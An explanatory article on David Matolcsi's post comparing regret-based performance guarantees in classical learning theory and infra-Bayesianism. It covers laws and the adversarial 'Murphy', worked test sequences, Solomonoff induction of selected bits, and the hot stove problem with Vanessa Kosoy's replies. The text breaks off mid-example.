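# David Matolcsi's comparison of performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism

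## What the two theories promise: regret, learnability and laws

"Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism" is a post that David Matolcsi published on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 28 February 2023. He wrote it as a scholar at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with experienced mentors. His mentor was Vanessa Kosoy, who had introduced infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel in 2020 as a new basis for the theory of learning agents. Matolcsi took his theorems from Kosoy and the academic literature, and added his own examples to find out how widely the theorems apply. He asked what one can prove about a learning agent when none of its hypotheses describes the world. He concluded that infra-Bayesianism yields better guarantees than the classical theory, but that they are so far "pretty weak".

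Both theories belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act, observe what follows and try to keep their losses low over many turns. A classical hypothesis is a complete probabilistic description of the world, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may be partial. For example, it may specify only that some probability lies between two limits. The agent then plans as if an opponent controlled everything the hypothesis leaves open.

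### Losses and regret

In each turn the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives an observation from another finite set. An *environment* gives the probability of each observation after every history of actions and observations. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after every history. The probability of an observation can depend on earlier turns, even distant ones. Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which covers the same classical material, gives the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. A lever might release seeds with certainty if the bird used a different lever last time, and with probability one half otherwise.

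Every turn brings a loss ℓ, which depends on the action and the observation, and the agent knows the loss function in advance. Matolcsi requires losses to stay within fixed bounds, because otherwise tiny probabilities of enormous losses could swamp everything else. The agent lives for ever, so a plain sum of losses could be infinite for every policy. A *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, avoids this by giving later losses less weight:

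L = (1 − γ) · (ℓ(0) + γ ℓ(1) + γ² ℓ(2) + …)

The weights add up to 1, so L is a weighted average of the losses per turn. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 turns account for about 63% of the weight. In general, the agent's effective lifespan is about 1/(1 − γ) turns.

The *regret* of a policy in an environment is its expected loss there minus the expected loss of the best policy for that environment. Regret is never negative, and it measures the extra expected loss from not knowing the environment in advance. Gelb proves that a best policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations.

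An agent that starts out ignorant has to spend some turns exploring, and how much those turns count depends on γ. The first thousand turns carry 63% of the total weight when γ = 0.999, but only 0.1% when γ = 0.999999. Learning theorists therefore study what happens as γ tends to 1. The agent has a *hypothesis class*, a set of environments that its policy should do well in. The class is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1. The regret may fall at different speeds in different environments.

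### Traps, bandits and Bayes-optimal policies

A class of just two environments can be unlearnable, even when each is learnable alone. In the first environment, playing action X on the first turn leads to Heaven, where the agent suffers the minimum loss forever, and any other action leads to Hell, where it suffers the maximum. In the second environment, the effects are reversed. If the minimum loss is 0, the maximum is 1, and the agent plays X on the first turn with probability p, its expected loss is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The best policy for each environment has zero loss, so these are also the agent's regrets. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, however long the agent lives.

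A *trap* is an action whose harm the agent can never undo. Neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. Matolcsi considers this a serious limit on any formal model of agents in the real world, where death is the most obvious trap. But infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve this problem, and he compares the theories only on learnable classes.

The simplest learnable case is a *bandit*, where the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the action just taken, as with a row of slot machines with fixed odds. A simple policy learns every class of bandits. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, but it never stops trying the others, though it does so less and less often. The averages approach the true expected losses by the law of large numbers, while the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero.

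A much wider class is partially observed Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The world is in one of several hidden states, the agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. A finite-state POMDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that leads from one to the other with probability 1, so no mistake is permanent. Any class of communicating finite-state POMDPs is learnable. Matolcsi cites a 2005 paper by Even-Dar and colleagues for this result.

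A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and the *Bayes-optimal* policy is the one with the lowest expected loss averaged over the prior. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member a positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to 0 on every member, and so also on average. The Bayes-optimal policies have an average regret at least as low, so theirs tends to 0 too. Their regret on any one hypothesis is at most this average divided by the hypothesis's prior probability, so it also tends to 0. For example, if a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and the average regret is 0.0001, the regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.01.

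Bayes-optimal policies are usually far too hard to compute, but there are practical algorithms with low regret. Matolcsi therefore prefers theorems that cover every low-regret policy, and uses theorems about Bayes-optimal policies only where he can't prove anything more general.

### Why the true environment is missing from the class

All these results concern environments inside the hypothesis class. An environment outside it is *non-realizable*, and Matolcsi gives two reasons, size and self-reference, why the real world is always non-realizable. First, an agent cannot hold a full model of a world larger than itself. Second, the world contains the agent, so a complete hypothesis would include a prediction of the agent's own behaviour, and the agent could adopt a policy of doing the opposite.

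Appel and Kosoy make the point in terms of computation in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (signed Diffractor and Vanessa). If the environment is computationally more complex than the learning algorithm, the algorithm cannot use a hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly. The real world contains the agent and may also contain more complex agents. Statisticians have long had theorems for non-realizable settings in which the learner only predicts or classifies, but Appel and Kosoy found few for agents whose actions affect what they see next. Kosoy said in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that they developed infra-Bayesianism to fill this gap.

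The gap is hard to close within the classical framework because regret is an expected value. A policy can behave absurdly after some history and still have low regret if every hypothesis makes that history very unlikely, but the true environment may produce it anyway. Matolcsi later uses test sequences that exploit this.

Appel and Kosoy proposed assuming less about the world. An agent that cannot learn the whole environment may still learn a property of it, such as "every other bit is 0". Ideally, the agent would be guaranteed to use this property well whatever the remaining bits are.

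### Laws and Murphy

A *law* is the infra-Bayesian form of such a property. It limits what the probabilities of events can be without fixing them exactly. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the possibilities within those limits, which economists and philosophers call Knightian uncertainty.

In Matolcsi's post, a law is structured like a POMDP, except that each state and action has a closed convex set of probability distributions over the next state instead of a single distribution. Gelb gives an example in *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, where she calls the version with visible states a supra-MDP. A conservation group decides each year whether to manage a local tiger population or do nothing. With management, the yearly probability of extinction is 6%. Without it, the probability is between 8% and 20%, depending on how well the subpopulations are connected, which the group cannot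 easily measure and which may change from year to year. The law includes every probability in that interval and does not treat any as more likely than the others.

To choose a policy, the agent imagines an opponent, Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and does the worst that the law allows. After each action Murphy picks a distribution from the permitted set, and chance then draws the next state from it. The expected loss of a policy π under a law Θ is the largest expected L that Murphy can bring about:

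E(π, Θ) = the maximum, over all of Murphy's strategies within Θ, of the expected value of L

The sets are convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. Adding these mixtures doesn't matter because Murphy picks the worst distribution, and no mixture is worse than the worst member of the original set, as Matolcsi points out in a very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism that he published two months later. The sets are closed so that a worst member always exists.

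The *worst-case value* of a law, V(Θ), is the expected loss that the best policy for that law suffers against Murphy. Regret then has the same form as before:

R(π, Θ) = E(π, Θ) − V(Θ)

A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret tending to 0 on every law in it as γ tends to 1. An ordinary environment is a law whose sets each contain one distribution, so the classical theory is a special case, and the Heaven and Hell pair is not learnable in infra-Bayesianism either. The classical result on priors also holds for laws, with the same proof. If a countable class of laws is learnable and a prior is positive on each law in it, then a policy that minimises the average of E(π, Θ) over that prior learns the class.

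### How an agent learns a law

The simplest laws are *infra-bandits*, which assign each action a fixed convex set of distributions over the next observation. In Matolcsi's example, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31% after action X, and observations 2 and 3 are equally likely after action Y.

Suppose that observation 1 carries a loss of 10 and the others carry none. If the agent plays X, Murphy can raise the probability of observation 1 to 31%, for an expected loss of 3.1. If it plays Y, Murphy can show observation 1 every time, since observations 2 and 3 are then equally likely at 0% each, and the loss is 10. The agent should therefore play X, and the worst-case value of the law is 3.1. If observation 2 carried the loss instead, the agent should play Y, because Murphy could give observation 2 a probability of 83% after X but only 50% after Y.

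Murphy need not use the same distribution every turn. He may keep the probability of observation 1 at 17% for a thousand turns and then move it to 31%, or let it depend on what the agent did long before. An infra-bandit therefore covers many environments that are not bandits. Murphy can also deceive the agent by holding back for a while, so that it learns the wrong lesson and he can do more damage later.

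Classes of infra-bandits are still learnable, and the same policy that learns ordinary bandits learns them. For each action, there is a highest expected loss per turn that Murphy can cause. Let c be the lowest of these losses and a the action that attains it. Always playing a keeps the expected loss per turn at or below c. No policy can guarantee less, because Murphy can respond to every action with the worst distribution for it, so the worst-case value of the law is c.

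Now let the agent follow the policy of playing whatever has the lowest average loss so far, with ever rarer exploration. Whatever Murphy does, his expected damage on a turn when the agent plays a is at most c. After enough such turns the average loss of a is at most c + ε with probability close to 1, for any small ε one cares to name. Murphy can make another action look attractive for a time. But the agent stays with that action only while its average is no higher than that of a, and switches as soon as it is. The agent's overall average therefore stays at about c + ε or below, apart from the shrinking cost of exploration, and its regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. (Matolcsi's text has γ tending to 0 and a bound of c − ε at this step. Both are slips: Murphy can hold the average at c, so no policy could push it lower.)

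The policy only has to keep the loss near c. It can do this without identifying the law or ever settling on the action that would have been best in hindsight, so the target is easier to meet.

Kosoy proved a more general theorem, that any class of finite-state communicating infra-POMDP laws is learnable. Matolcsi states it without the proof. He defines "communicating" as before, but also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 no matter what Murphy does within the law. Taken literally, this definition excludes some infra-bandits that the theorem ought to cover. Matolcsi turns an infra-bandit into an infra-POMDP by treating each observation as a state. In his own example, Murphy can keep observation 2 from ever appearing by mixing observations 1 and 3 after X and always showing observation 1 after Y. The agent then has no way to reach state 2, so the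 infra-bandit is not communicating.

In *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, Gelb mentions an alternative definition that removes this difficulty. If the loss comes with the transition instead of being part of the state, an infra-bandit has a single state and is trivially communicating. One can treat observations the same way. The condition then concerns only the parts of the world that affect what can happen later, which fits Matolcsi's rule of thumb that a class is learnable when no short run of mistakes loses too much. The tiger law fails the condition under either definition, because an extinct population can't come back. The difficulty doesn't arise for the regret bounds that Gelb lists, because they concern processes that return to their starting state after a fixed number of turns.

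### From regret to a bound on loss

Low regret against an imaginary opponent matters only if it limits the losses in a real environment. The link takes two steps. Let e be an environment that the law Θ allows, in the sense that Murphy could produce the same observations with the same probabilities without breaking Θ. Imitating e is then one of Murphy's options, and since he picks the worst option for the agent, no policy has a higher expected loss in e than it has against him. By the definition of regret, the loss against him is V(Θ) + R(π, Θ). Hence:

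expected loss of π in e ≤ V(Θ) + R(π, Θ)

Matolcsi's comparison depends on this inequality, although he does not state it as a theorem. Gelb states a version of it for simplified models. She merges states of a large decision process to get a small law that the full process satisfies. Any bound on a policy's loss under this law then also holds in the full process.

The environment e need not be in the hypothesis class, as long as some law in the class allows it. If the class is learnable, the regret term tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, and the agent's loss ends up at or below that law's worst-case value. If several laws in the class allow e, this holds for each of them, and the lowest worst-case value gives the best bound. In the infra-bandit example, where observation 1 carries a loss of 10, the agent's long-run average loss is at most 3.1 in every environment within the stated limits, including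 one where the probabilities follow a rule too complex for any computer.

The classical theory gives a stronger guarantee for environments in the class. In these environments, the agent's expected loss equals the best policy's expected loss plus the regret, so a patient agent does nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the start. The classical regret bounds don't cover any other environments, where the loss may be as high as the loss function permits.

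The infra-Bayesian bound covers more environments because it is a weaker guarantee. It compares the agent with the best policy against Murphy, who may choose an environment much worse for the agent than e. Suppose that in the real environment observation 1 never follows action Y. An agent that always played Y would lose nothing, but an agent with an average loss of 3.1 would still satisfy the inequality. The bound would fall to 0 only if the class also contained a law that rules out observation 1 after Y.

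## The same test sequences under both theories

In most of Matolcsi's examples, the agent has two actions, X and Y, and Y's loss is 1 higher than X's whatever the agent observes, so Y is a *dominated* action. The environments are *oblivious*, meaning that their observations don't depend on what the agent does, so playing Y never reduces later losses. A sensible agent should almost never play it. Matolcsi looks for *failure modes*, which are patterns of observations on which a policy behaves badly although its regret on every hypothesis is low.

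### The sequence 010101…

Suppose first that all the agent's hypotheses are bandits and that the loss depends only on the action, with a loss of 0 for X and 1 for Y. The agent starts with Y and keeps playing it as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first deviation from this pattern, it plays X forever.

This policy has low regret on every bandit. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern survives k turns with probability 1/2^k, and the regret is

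(1 − γ) · (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Matolcsi takes the fair coin to be the worst case. A coin that shows 1 about 27% of the time is slightly worse, because the pattern begins with a 0, but the regret never exceeds 2.16(1 − γ) and so still tends to 0. Yet in an environment that really produces 010101…, the agent plays Y for ever and loses 1 on every turn, the highest loss possible.

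The problem remains if the environment is a little noisy. The policy could also play Y whenever, in a history of length n, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighbouring observations are equal. Long histories of this kind are still extremely unlikely under any bandit. Matolcsi admits that the example is contrived, since there is no obvious reason why training would produce such a policy. But he wants guarantees, and the example shows that low regret on the class does not provide one.

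With these losses, an infra-Bayesian agent passes the test if its class includes the law that allows any observation at any time. The worst-case value of this law is 0, because the agent can always play X. Against the policy above, Murphy could continue the pattern and make the agent lose 1 on every turn, so the policy would have a regret of 1.

Matolcsi therefore makes the test harder by giving observation 1 a loss of 10, in addition to the loss from the action. He argues that the failure mode still persists in a class of infra-bandits. Let b be the highest probability of a 1 that the law allows. If b is below 99%, the pattern lasts 2n turns with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, whatever Murphy does, and the regret is at most (1 − γ²)/(1 − 0.99γ²). This bound is too weak to be useful at γ = 0.99, where it is 0.67, but it falls to 0.02 at γ = 0.9999 and tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. If b is 99%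 or more, Murphy can inflict a loss of at least 9.9 a turn by showing 1s as often as possible. Keeping up the pattern would inflict only 6 a turn, 5 from the observations and 1 from Y. Murphy therefore has no reason to exploit the failure mode, so it adds almost nothing to the regret.

The argument has a gap, because an infra-bandit may constrain the two actions differently. Suppose a law forces observation 0 after X and leaves the observation open after Y. Always playing X gives no loss, so the worst-case value is 0. Murphy cannot cause a loss of 9.9 a turn here, since the agent switches to X as soon as he breaks the pattern. He does better to continue the pattern forever, which causes a loss of 6 a turn. The policy therefore has a regret of about 6 on this law and does not learn the class.

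The argument does work for laws in which the action makes no difference to the observations. It also works for all infra-bandits with a modified policy, in which the agent tries X less and less often while the pattern lasts and follows the general learning policy for infra-bandits once it breaks. Under the law above, the first X on a turn when a 1 is due produces a 0 and ends the pattern. The pattern can continue through repeated trials of X only if, under the law, Murphy can show a 1 with certainty after either action. In that case the worst-case value is 10, and an agent that loses 6 a turn has no regret. Matolcsi's conclusion still holds because the new policy plays Y on nearly every turn in the real sequence.

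The bound on loss from the previous section leads to the same result. Only the infra-bandit that allows everything allows 010101… whatever the agent does, and its worst-case value is 10. The agent loses 6 when it could have lost 5, but the bound only guarantees a loss of at most 10.

### The square-free sequence

A simple finite-state machine produces 010101…, so an agent that learns all communicating finite-state POMDPs can't fail on that sequence. Matolcsi then turns to a sequence that no finite-state machine produces, which has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

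A finite-state hypothesis can keep giving a sequence a high probability only if the sequence eventually repeats, and the square-free sequence never does. A classical agent can therefore play Y for as long as it sees this sequence, adding almost no regret. Matolcsi stresses that the sequence is highly regular and could arise naturally, rather than being a random string that happens to match the failure mode.

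No finite-state law describes the whole sequence either, but a law can describe part of it. Matolcsi uses the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, which leaves 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the bits open. If the agent always plays X, Murphy shows a 1 on each open bit, so the worst-case loss is about 6.67. The share of numbers that are square-free is 6/π², or 60.8%, so an agent that always played Y on the real sequence would lose 6.08 from the observations and 1 from its actions. The total of 7.08 is more than 6.67, so an agent that has learned the law cannot fail by always playing Y.

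The guarantee rules out constant failure, but it leaves room for a good deal of Y. The agent can play Y on up to 59% of turns before its loss reaches 6.67. Laws that cover more squares leave less room:

| Positions fixed at 0: multiples of | Worst-case value | Share of turns on which the agent may play Y | Turns before the law repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.50 | 100% | 4 |
| 4 and 9 | 6.67 | 59% | 36 |
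| 4, 9 and 25 | 6.40 | 32% | 900 |
| 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 6.27 | 19% | 44,100 |

If the class contains only the law about multiples of 4, the guarantee doesn't rule out any behavior, because even constant failure gives a loss below 7.50. If the class contains the whole series of laws, the share of Y must tend to 0 as γ tends to 1, because the worst-case values tend to 6.08. But the laws soon become large, and an agent with a given lifespan may not have time to learn the later ones.

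Matolcsi thinks this example illustrates the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. A class of laws might be small enough for the agent to handle and still contain, for each environment the agent is likely to meet, a law close enough to rule out serious failures. He leaves open whether such a class exists and what "likely to meet" should mean.

### Guessing the fourth bits

In his shorter post of April 2023, Matolcsi turns the square-free sequence into a guessing game in which the agent loses 1 for each bit it guesses wrong. A classical agent with finite-state hypotheses may get every bit wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class includes the law "every fourth bit is 0" is guaranteed to get a certain share of its guesses right. But it is not guaranteed to get the fourth bits right, and Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this.

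The share depends on when Murphy chooses the bits. If he chooses each bit after seeing the guess, he can make every guess on the open bits wrong. The best policy then gets every fourth bit right, and the guaranteed share is 1/4. But a law can make Murphy fix each bit, out of the agent's sight, before the agent guesses. The agent can then guess the open bits at random and get half of them right whatever Murphy does. The guaranteed share rises to 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, or 62.5%.

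On the square-free sequence, an agent that always guesses 1 gets every fourth bit wrong and is still right 60.8% of the time. Matolcsi says that the theory permits this behaviour, which is true if the guarantee is 1/4 but not if it is 5/8 (62.5%). The agent misses 5/8 narrowly, and would reach it by guessing 0 on about 7% of the fourth bits. Adding more squares helps less than it did before. Even the whole series of laws guarantees only 69.6%, because none of them requires a 1 at the square-free positions.

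Kosoy did not think the agent should have to get the fourth bits right. In a comment on the shorter post, she pointed out that a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess, through physical causes or a purely logical connection. The agent's individual actions matter only as a means to doing well overall. This is a good reason not to demand correct fourth bits in every environment. But the square-free sequence is the same whatever the agent guesses, so an agent that misses the fourth bits there gains nothing in return.

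### Bayes-optimal agents and false promises

All these failures are possible because requiring low regret doesn't fully determine a policy's actions. Bayes-optimality is a stricter requirement, because the policy must have the lowest possible expected loss under the prior. Matolcsi shows that a Bayes-optimal policy never plays a dominated action if all the agent's hypotheses are oblivious environments and at least one of them, such as a sequence of fair coin flips, gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability.

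If an optimal policy played Y after some history, replacing that Y with X would leave the observations unchanged and lower the expected loss, contradicting the policy's optimality. The second condition is needed because actions after a history of probability zero don't affect the expected loss, so an optimal policy could do anything there. Under these conditions, the agent plays X throughout 010101… and the square-free sequence, even if neither is in its class.

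The proof fails if the agent thinks that its actions might influence later observations, and Matolcsi's next example exploits this. The agent again loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and it loses 1 more by playing Y than by playing X. The environment is oblivious, but the agent doesn't know this. After a while, the observations begin to spell out a message repeatedly in Morse code. According to the message, the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will see only 0s for 1,000 turns. The agent complies, but the promised 0s don't come. The observations then spell out an apology for the lie and the same promise for turn 10,000, and so on.

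Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for each n the prior includes a fairly probable hypothesis under which such messages appear until turn 10ⁿ and the promise is true, while all other hypotheses make the messages very unlikely. Each new message then convinces the agent again. None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because the consequences of each promise end after a fixed number of turns. The class is learnable, but it does not include the environment in which the promises are false.

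The agent stops complying when the next reward is too far away. Playing Y on turn t costs 1 now and, if the promise is true, saves 10 at about turn 10t. If the agent gives the promise a probability of one half, it complies as long as

5 · γ^(9t) > 1, that is, until about turn ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)) ≈ 0.18/(1 − γ)

Matolcsi writes the second inequality backwards and concludes that the agent plays Y "for most of its life". The agent actually plays Y for about 18% of its effective lifespan, which gives a discounted loss of about 0.16. This loss does not shrink as γ tends to 1, so the agent still fails. If the deadlines doubled each time instead of growing tenfold, the same rough calculation would give 1.6/(1 − γ) turns playing Y and a loss of about 0.8, which would justify "most of its life".

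An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same trick. Suppose its prior favours laws that oblige Murphy to send such messages and keep his promises, and no other law with a substantial prior obliges him to send messages. When the agent sees such a message, it reasons that an unconstrained Murphy would have shown 1s instead of wasting turns on the 0s in the code. The only good explanation left is that the promise is true, so the agent plays Y.

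Both versions need a contrived prior. Matolcsi expects a prior based on simplicity to do better, because a world that rewards the agent for disobeying the message is about as simple as one that gives the promised reward for obeying it. He notes that such a prior might solve the problem in both theories, in which case the example would favour neither.

### Can Solomonoff induction predict the even bits?

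The standard simplicity prior belongs to *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that no computer can run exactly. It combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. If a computable process generates the sequence, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Matolcsi considers sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. For example, every even bit may be 0 while the odd bits are arbitrary and perhaps uncomputable. He asks whether the odd bits could contain messages that announce exceptions to the rule and repeatedly fool the predictor.

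Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that if a computable rule predicts some of the bits in a sequence and is always right when it does, then the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct value on those bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The theorem holds only for the normalised version of Solomonoff induction. Some programs stop producing output, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, yet the raw probability of the correct even-numbered bit does not tend to 1. Earlier results about Solomonoff induction had not depended on whether the probabilities were normalised.

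To prove the theorem, they cut off each program at its first mistake on a bit covered by the rule. The shortened program acts like one that prints a finite string and halts. As the observed sequence grows, the weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that reproduce the sequence. This last step relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of that result and gave a different argument, which also shows how fast the errors shrink.

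The error on a bit is the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong value. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the squares of the errors on the bits covered by a rule have a finite sum, so the errors tend to 0. But the sum of the errors can be unbounded. Even for the rule that every even bit is 0, some sequences of length N give a total error of at least the order of log N/(log log N)². This rules out the bound Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, in which the total would be at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the rule. The total grows at most slightly faster than (log N)², however, so the average error per bit tends to 0.

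Matolcsi also asks whether the forecasts for the even bits converge to 80% when each even bit is 0 with probability 80%, independently of all the others. This is a special case of a question that Lattimore and colleagues left open. In 2023, Matolcsi guessed that the answer was yes but would be hard to prove.

Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the answer is yes for a variant of the method in which programs can consult a *reflective oracle*. This imaginary device answers questions about the output of other programs that use it. It answers at random in borderline cases, which prevents paradoxes in which a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

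With the oracle, the predictor can include among the hypotheses it combines one that gives 80% for a 0 on every even bit and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. This hypothesis's advantage over the predictor, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the observed bits, has a fixed limit, however long the sequence. All of the advantage comes from the even bits, so the predictor's forecasts there can't stay away from 80%. If the limit were 100 bits, for example, those forecasts would be off by more than ten percentage points on at most about 3,500 turns on average.

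The same proof covers rules that only keep the probability of the next bit between two computable limits. With probability 1, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted interval, even though the rule does not specify where in the interval the true probability lies. Such rules are laws for an agent that only predicts. Kusum compares the theorem with an earlier one by Kosoy, who constructed a special forecaster that learns partial models. In Kusum's theorem, a mixture of complete hypotheses also learns them, with the help of the oracle. The proof does not apply to the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, which has no access to hypotheses that copy its own forecasts, and Kusum leaves the question of noisy bits open for that predictor.

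These theorems are about prediction. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that chooses actions to minimise its expected loss under a Solomonoff prior would learn to play X in every oblivious environment. One would first have to remove hypotheses with traps from the prior, since otherwise the class is not learnable. Even then, a small probability of a large future reward could make the agent play Y, whereas a predictor gains nothing from a wrong forecast.

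## The hot stove problem and Kosoy's replies

Matolcsi's standard example of a simple regularity is that touching a hot stove burns your hand. An agent should be able to learn this and avoid the stove, even if it understands little else about the world. His main objection in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* is that the infra-Bayesian regret bound does not guarantee that the agent will do so.

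### How good luck weakens the guarantee

Matolcsi describes an agent that already knows the stove burns. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it expects from Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, so it keeps away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would lose by such a trick. The agent has no plan for this situation and may touch the stove.

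An example shows why the bound allows this. Suppose that a burn adds a loss of 1, and everything else in a turn adds between 0 and 2. The agent has learned the law that touching the stove always burns, which leaves everything else open. The worst-case loss under this law is 2 per turn, because the agent can avoid the stove but Murphy can make everything else as bad as possible. The agent's long-run average loss is therefore at most 2 in any environment the law allows. If everything else adds 2 per turn, the agent can't keep touching the stove without exceeding the bound. If it adds 1.5, the agent can touch the stove on half its turns, and if it adds 1 or less, on every turn.

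The bound limits only the total loss. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the same guarantee in terms of total reward. Neither version ensures that any particular action is sensible.

Still, the agent cannot waste more than it gained through luck. Suppose one lucky turn made it touch the stove for the rest of its life. Murphy would give up 2 on that turn to inflict an extra 1 on every later turn, so this policy would have a regret of nearly 1. An agent with low regret can therefore keep touching the stove only if it keeps getting lucky.

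Matolcsi admits that his story is "somewhat unfair", since the problem arises only when no law in the class explains enough of the luck. If a law explains most of it, the law's worst-case value is close to the real loss, so the agent can waste little. Likewise, with the square-free sequence, the agent could play the dominated action less often when the laws covered more squares. But Matolcsi does not know what class of laws could explain every run of good luck closely enough.

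### Laws about average losses

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of is to add laws stating that the stove always burns and that everything else gives an average loss of at most c per turn, for many values of c. If the average loss from everything else is 1.2 per turn, the law with c = 1.25 allows burns on only 5% of turns. More closely spaced values of c would allow even fewer.

He rejects this remedy because he sees no workable way to define the average. The environment may produce longer and longer runs of good and bad observations, such as one good and one bad, then two and two, then three and three. Half of the observations are good in the long run, but a bad run eventually fills any fixed window. Every law that requires a minimum number of good observations per window, such as 35 in every 100 turns, is therefore false.

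This objection matters less for an agent with a limited lifespan. In the sequence just described, the runs are only about 1,000 turns long by turn 1,000,000. A law with a window of 100,000 turns would hold throughout a life of 1,000,000 turns, if the agent had time to learn it. But it would fail for agents that live much longer, and learnability is about what happens as the lifespan grows without limit.

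Alternatively, the average could cover the agent's whole life, weighted by γ. The law would then contain γ, but the definition of learnability holds the law fixed while γ tends to 1. Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. At γ = 0.999, that is 500 burns in an effective lifespan of 1,000 turns. The agent can test the law only by enduring all 500, and the first 500 turns carry 39% of the total weight. It suffers for nothing if the law is false, but by not trying it would miss a fortune if the law is true. A longer life does not help, because the number of burns grows with it. If the law specified 10,000 burns instead, the test would take up only 1% of the weight at γ = 0.999999, and less for more patient agents.

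The example shows that laws cannot be allowed to depend on γ arbitrarily, but it does not show that laws about average losses are unlearnable. The best policy for each of these laws is never to touch the stove, so an agent that tries the stove a few times and then leaves it alone has low regret on all of them. Allowing such laws while excluding the golden stove would require redefining learnability, which Matolcsi does not attempt.

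### Exploration and optimistic algorithms

Kosoy replied in the comments that the story misinterprets the agent's behaviour. The agent might touch the stove because it is exploring hypotheses under which doing so is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without exploring. She thought the hot stove example biases readers towards seeing a mistake. People who played with chemicals may also have looked stupid, but their experiments led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

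Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned about the stove, which had burnt its hand many times. He accepted that every agent must explore and will sometimes get burnt, but he found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would apply what it had learned. He allowed that this might be unavoidable.

Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm with low regret wouldn't do so without a reason. She had in mind something like UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm for bandits. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), explains how it works. The agent tries every action once. From then on, it gives each action an optimistic estimate and picks the action with the best one. In terms of losses, the estimate is

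average loss so far − 2√(ln N / t)

where N is the total number of turns and t is the number of times the agent has tried the action. If the estimate is accurate, the agent has chosen well. If it is too optimistic, the agent learns something and the estimate becomes more realistic, which cannot happen very often. For example, if the stove always costs 1 and another action always costs 0, the agent touches the stove at most 37 times in 10,000 turns and at most 56 times in a million.

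The thesis also contains a version for laws. The agent keeps a set of laws that are plausible given its observations, and selects the one that allows the best result against Murphy. It plays the best action for this law until it can narrow the set substantially, then permanently removes the laws that fit badly and selects again. Once it has removed every law under which touching the stove is the best action, it will not touch the stove again, however lucky its later results are.

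*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner that instead starts with a small set of outcomes it considers possible and enlarges the set when observations fall outside it. The learner judges each action by the worst outcome in the set. Because the set only grows, an action's rating never improves, so good luck cannot make the stove look more attractive.

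These algorithms support Kosoy's expectation, but they are for bandit-like laws, in which earlier events do not change what an action can do. In a richer class, the agent might consider a law under which touching the stove is rewarded on sunny days after the agent finds a coin, and even a thousand burns in the rain would not refute that law. Matolcsi was also looking for a theorem about every policy with low regret, which the good behaviour of particular algorithms does not provide.

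### Robustly optimal policies

Kosoy's argument also assumed that the agent follows a reasonable optimal policy for the law it has selected. A law can have several optimal policies, some of them wasteful. She later gave a simple example in which action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 0.1. A good observation adds no loss, a bad one adds 1, and the law allows any observation at any time.

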